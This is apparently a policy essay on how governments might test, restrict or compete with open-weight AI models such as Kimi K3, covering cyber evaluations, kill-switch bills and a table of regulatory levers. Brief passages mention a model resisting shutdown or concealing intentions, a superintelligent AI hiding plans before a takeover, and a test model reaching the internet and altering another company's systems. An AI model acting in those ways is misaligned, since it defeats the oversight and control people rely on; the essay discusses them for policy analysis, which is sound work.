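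### What testers learned about K3 in a week

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 recent weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 weaknesses on average.

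The other exercise simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company by itself if someone gave it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders and was built with a route through it, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

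The testers call these results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill comes from ExploitBench alone. They didn't test whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon. A week is therefore long enough for a useful first look at one danger, but not for a full safety assessment. If a developer published its weights on the first day, outsiders wouldn't have that week for testing.

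K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but this matters less for an open-weight model because users who run it themselves can get round the safeguards anyway, as CAISI points out in its evaluation of GLM-5.2. Testers therefore need to know what the model can do without safeguards. This makes it hard to write a fair common standard, because a closed model with dangerous abilities could pass if its developer's filters work, while an equally capable open model would have to fail. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules that penalise open models would favour closed ones and hand leadership in open models to other countries. Treating the two differently is still reasonable where the danger is serious, since only the closed model's developer can change its filters later.

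### Who would test, and what happens to a model that fails

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The bill would require developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months to check that they were following their own safety plans. They would also have to disclose their risk assessment results before each release. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft includes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and $300 million for CAISI over three years.

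The sponsors later split the draft into several bills. One, the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations review the developers. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an industry body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

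A new market of private auditors may be unnecessary when only about five companies are at the frontier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent. It discusses a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release but wouldn't let it block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement would mean little if CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time. Remler, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, thinks $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation that regularly covered Chinese models. Money isn't the only problem, though, because Remler saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, and the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

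Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes keeping every model, American or Chinese, off the US market until it passes tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control. The government could also withdraw a model from the market if later tests found a flaw. Failing a test would not stop a developer in Beijing from publishing a model's weights. The essay notes that China already screens every model offered to its public. Chinese officials mainly check political content, so their screening is a better precedent for requiring foreign companies to take a test than for running a neutral one.

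MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would rely on hosts such as Hugging Face and the large cloud companies to block models that fail a test. If a foreign developer's model failed, only that model would be banned from use, which is much narrower than banning everything from China. The failed test would also give the government the evidence of harm that a court would probably want. The ban could still be evaded in the same ways as any other use ban. MacCarthy argues that governments ban guns even though criminals disobey, and that attackers still need somewhere to get and run a model. This is fairly persuasive for K3, which needs a data-centre server, but much less so for a model that fits on a laptop. MacCarthy accepts that hosts outside American jurisdiction are a real gap and wants China's help in closing it.

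Remler prefers to start with voluntary standards. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can write them but can't make them binding. Its earlier guidance on protecting sensitive government information became mandatory for defence contractors only when the Pentagon put it into contracts. Standards for AI models could similarly spread through cloud companies and large buyers. Test results could later support a Commerce Department rule against particular models. This would take longer than MacCarthy's plan but would need no new law.

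### The White House left open models out

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a programme in which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration finished the rules in early August and discussed them with American companies on 4 August. Officials told the companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt from testing, according to the Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption.

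Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that month that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. His argument supports updating tests often, but it applies equally to closed and open models.

MacCarthy makes a similar point with an example from Meta. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta then promised to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy says it makes little sense for that decision to exempt the new model from the tests its predecessor would face. If anything, the opposite rule would make more sense, because Meta can correct a model on its own servers but not the copies people have downloaded.

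Other critics worry about competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

The exemption changed little for Moonshot, because the programme is voluntary and a Chinese developer would have had little reason to give the US government an unreleased model. CAISI can still test any model it can download or pay to use. The larger loss is CAISI's early access to American open models such as Meta's.

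The framework is hard to judge more fully because the White House hasn't published it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right has asked for the framework's release, and that large companies got a preview but open-source developers mostly didn't.

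### What a shutdown duty could require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown, or acting in unintended ways that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage. Companies that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Companies could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't pause the order.

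The duties would apply to a company that runs a model, sells access through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the model must also have taken computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Many Chinese models might fall below that. The largest Chinese training runs that Epoch AI knew of in October took about 580,000 days of work by a single H100. At Hyperstack's discount rate of $2 an hour, this would cost

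580,000 × 24 × $2 ≈ $28 million.

Even at twice that price, it would come to only $56 million. K3 could still qualify because the department would set the price used and might also count failed experiments, but that is far from certain.

If it did, and Amazon earned enough from serving K3, the government could order Amazon to stop running the model but couldn't shut down a copy on a hospital's own server. A university that offered K3 only for academic use would be exempt. Once the weights are public, the duty can therefore apply only to large commercial services.

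The bill could affect future releases much more, depending on how one phrase is interpreted. A company must be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". If that means the company's own service, Meta could publish weights and keep the ability to shut down its API. If it means the model wherever it runs, Meta could never comply after publishing, and the bill would amount to a publication ban for large developers. The department would have to settle this in its rules, and the bill requires it to consider how companies make their weights available. The narrower reading seems more likely. In August the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) reported that he considered the bill urgent because closed models were already hacking other companies.

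Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop an attack. He also expects companies to meet the government's minimum standard and then stop competing on safety. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that kill-switch proposals don't make clear who decides, what they shut off and when. The Lieu bill names the decision-maker, but some of its triggers, such as a model concealing an "intention", would be very hard to establish in an emergency.

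The government's June order to Anthropic showed that it already has an improvised kill switch. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for that order plausible. The bill would improve the process for closed models by defining it and adding a right of appeal, but it may also encourage other countries to choose open models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told diplomats to push back on talk of an American kill switch. A foreign bank worried about a kill switch could avoid it by running a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines.

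Other switches don't depend on who holds the weights. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to work. A company could use it on an agent built on K3, but an attacker wouldn't install it. The article also mentions a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that stop working without a valid licence. Such chips could in principle let officials shut down a server running K3, if they knew which chips were in it. The proposal wouldn't affect chips already sold without the feature, and Huawei would have no reason to add an American switch to its own.

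### Competing with Chinese models instead

The industry letter of 24 July asks the US government to support open weights rather than restrict them. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories on the copy Nvidia published. A later copy has more than 250, including Amazon, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic. Many signatories sell the chips or cloud services that people need to run open models, and another, DoorDash, uses Chinese models.

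The signatories of Nvidia's letter want more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and public investment in shared training data, tools and tests. They ask officials to avoid "premature restrictions" and not to treat ordinary distillation as theft. They accept that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. They do not mention mandatory testing or, as Remler notes, China.

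Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies wanted more scrutiny of open models. OpenAI's signature doesn't necessarily contradict this, since a company can support testing and oppose a ban. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that such scrutiny could protect the largest companies from competitors. A testing rule would be less open to that criticism if the government paid for the tests and applied them only to models above a high capability threshold.

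The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that Congress protect closed developers from antitrust claims if they cooperate on security. In return, these companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. According to an essay in Just Security, closed developers want to share information about security threats and distillation, but competition law isn't clear enough for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other firms.

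A release schedule would help businesses, which currently can't tell when the next strong American open model will appear. Hosting companies would also compete to serve the models cheaply, as they do with Chinese ones. Licences matter too. Among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use the permissive Apache or MIT licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

The institute admits that few models would be both good enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Open models follow closed ones so closely that an American developer would have to publish a model within four to ten months of first selling it, before users had a better Chinese one. Releasing a two-year-old model would meet a loosely worded obligation but attract few users. Publishing the weights would also let anyone distil the model without limit, which the developers had hoped to prevent.

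Congress could remove the developers' reason to accept the release schedule by giving them the antitrust protection without requiring the schedule in return. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, the bill on sharing information about distillation, would partly do this. Supporters of the trade would need to attach the schedule to that bill before it passes.

The more modest Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from adopting American open models and work with companies to remove those obstacles. The department would also publish assessments of foreign adversaries' models and compare their cost and performance with American ones, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from the sponsor's office. Evans introduced the bill on 27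 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026), and it passed the subcommittee on 1 September. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the same two aims of promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

Evans's office mentions no money for training models, the main expense. The comparisons could still be useful, provided the department reported unwelcome results, such as a Chinese model being cheaper and just as secure. The bill covers open models that Americans develop, so models from France's Mistral wouldn't qualify. It is less clear how the department would treat an American model built on Chinese weights, like Cursor's Composer 2.

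Republican Senator Jim Banks asked the administration both to encourage American open models and to make it harder for Chinese developers to use American chips, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*.

All of these proposals aim to reduce China's market share. They would do little to prevent misuse, and could make it slightly worse, since a criminal can download a strong American model as easily as a Chinese one.

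### Waiting for a first serious incident

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI risk, argues for waiting to seek a ban in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He expects that open weights will eventually prove too dangerous to allow, but doesn't think people worried about AI should fight for a ban now. He argues that the industry coalition is strong and would probably win, and that a failed campaign would use up goodwill needed elsewhere. He also thinks governments dislike paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly after one, so he would press for early action only against dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its plans until it is ready to take over.

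He thinks criminal hacking will give plenty of warning, with damage rising gradually and governments stepping in long before the internet collapses. He also assumes that closed models will stay about six months ahead of open ones, giving their developers time to warn others and prepare. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes a somewhat shorter lead on hacking, where GLM-5.2 most closely matched a closed model released 4.3 months earlier.

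The argument is weaker for biological attacks, as Alexander partly concedes. He notes that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by people outside governments killed nobody. He thinks AI should double attackers' effectiveness before it multiplies it a thousandfold, so he expects a small attack to come first and alarm everyone. But such attacks are rare, and AI might go from helping attackers a little to helping them enormously before anyone tries one.

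A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of attempts. Suppose AI takes eighteen months to go from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous, and attackers who use it strike at random, once every two years on average. The chance of no attack during that period, and so no warning, is

e^(−1.5 ÷ 2) ≈ 47%.

If there were four attacks a year, the chance of missing the warning would be e^(−6), or about 0.2%. Alexander thinks AI would make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, which would move the chance towards 0.2%. Nobody has good data on this, and even a small chance is serious if the first attack could kill millions.

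Waiting has another drawback, which applies to hacking too. By the time a government acts in response to an incident, the model involved and every earlier one will be in circulation, so a ban will stop only their successors. Governments also may not react as he predicts. The DeepSeek-assisted break-ins at South Korean banks came a few weeks after his essay but led to no American ban. Perhaps the damage was too small, or too far from Washington, to be the kind of shock he has in mind.

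Governments can prepare for incidents while they wait. One option NTIA compared in 2024 was to monitor open models continuously and build the staff and skills to respond, which would be expensive but would shorten the delay after an incident. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points to safeguards outside the model, such as banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials. These would still work after the weights were public.

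### The levers side by side

Legal obstacles in the table are American unless it says otherwise.

| Lever | Acts on | Who must comply | Released copies | Future releases | Main leak | Legal obstacle | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication ban | The decision to publish | Developers within reach | No effect | Can stop them | Developers elsewhere; leaks | Rules against prior restraint; much weaker limits in China | China's draft left publishing easy, but some firms weakened models |
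| EU recall | Supply and support in Europe | The developer | Official supply ends; copies remain | May deter European launches | Mirrors and derivatives | EU law doesn't define a model recall | Only information requests so far |
| Procurement ban | Government systems and contracts | Agencies and contractors | Leave government work | Little effect | Models under other names | Few, with evidence of risk | Agencies dropped DeepSeek; one site reportedly used Alibaba's model |
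| Private use ban | Business use and hosting | Companies and hosts | Lawful use falls; copies remain | Smaller US market | Foreign hosts; private users | Almost certainly needs a new law | No US ban on weights yet |
| Entity List | Supplies to the developer | Exporters | No direct effect | Chips harder to get | Chinese suppliers; new companies | Few | Z.ai, listed in 2025, still publishes |
| Host removal or liability | Downloads and hosted use | Hosts and clouds | Large models become hard to run | Harder to distribute | Re-uploads; foreign hosts | Free speech; limits on presidential power | About a tenth of Civitai's deleted models turned up on Hugging Face |
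| Payment cut-off | Sales and subscriptions | Card companies and banks | Sites may delete free files | Less revenue | Other payment systems | Officials can't coerce companies | Civitai lost half its Buzz buyers but survived |
| Blocking sanctions | All dealings with the developer | US persons | Hosts may drop them | Developer loses US services | Other people's copies; Chinese money | Exemption for information | Threatened in July, not imposed |
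| Funding limits | Investment and grants | Investors and grant recipients | No effect | Slow poorer developers | Chinese private and state money | Listed shares exempt; free speech limits on grants | Moonshot and DeepSeek raised billions |
| Chip limits | Training | Chip suppliers and data centres | No effect | Delay large models | Huawei; smuggling; efficient designs | Disputed power over chips already abroad | Moonshot reportedly fears a year between releases |
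| Measures against distillation | Closed models' answers | Closed developers; accused labs | No effect | Slow post-training | Answers from open models | Competition law; proof of copying | A source partly blames them for GLM-5.5's delay |
| Testing before release | Publication or market access | Developers; hosts of foreign models | Hosts may have to drop failures | Could block domestic failures | Publication abroad | Compulsory tests need a law with deadlines | K3's first test took a week |
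| Shutdown duty | Hosted services | Large providers | Stops some hosted use | Depends on the wording | Self-hosted copies | Needs a new law | Government order took Fable offline within hours |
| Support for US open models | Demand for Chinese models | Only companies that accept terms | Some users switch | More American releases | Better or cheaper Chinese models | Safe harbour needs Congress | No results yet |
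| Waiting | Nothing at first | Nobody | No effect | No effect until an incident | Models published meanwhile | None | DeepSeek-assisted bank attacks led to no US ban |

### What fits together and what doesn't

Testing works well with most of the restrictions because it gives officials a reason to single out a model. A host ban limited to models that failed would be easier to defend in court than one based on nationality, and companies could predict which models it would cover. Procurement rules could use the same results. But a capability limit strict enough to catch every model useful for hacking would also block the American releases meant to replace Kimi and Qwen. A government that wanted both a limit and those releases would have to tolerate a fair amount of hacking ability and refuse outright only models that pose rarer dangers, such as serious help with biological weapons.

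Combining chip limits with support for American open models, as Banks proposes, also makes sense if the aim is to reduce China's market share. The two policies partly cancel out as ways to reduce misuse, because new American models would fill the gap left by the chip limits. For that aim, chip limits are better combined with faster security fixes, which can be made during the delay the limits create.

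Sanctions on Moonshot could strengthen pressure on hosts because of K3's licence. Remler reports that the licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3 commercially. Blocking sanctions would forbid American companies from making that agreement.

The same sanctions would make it harder to extend testing abroad. MacCarthy and the Just Security essay both call for China's cooperation in dealing with dangerous models outside American reach. Beijing is unlikely to accept shared tests while Washington is freezing the assets of China's leading AI companies. China would also have less to gain from its models passing, because a sanctioned developer couldn't sell in the United States whatever its score.
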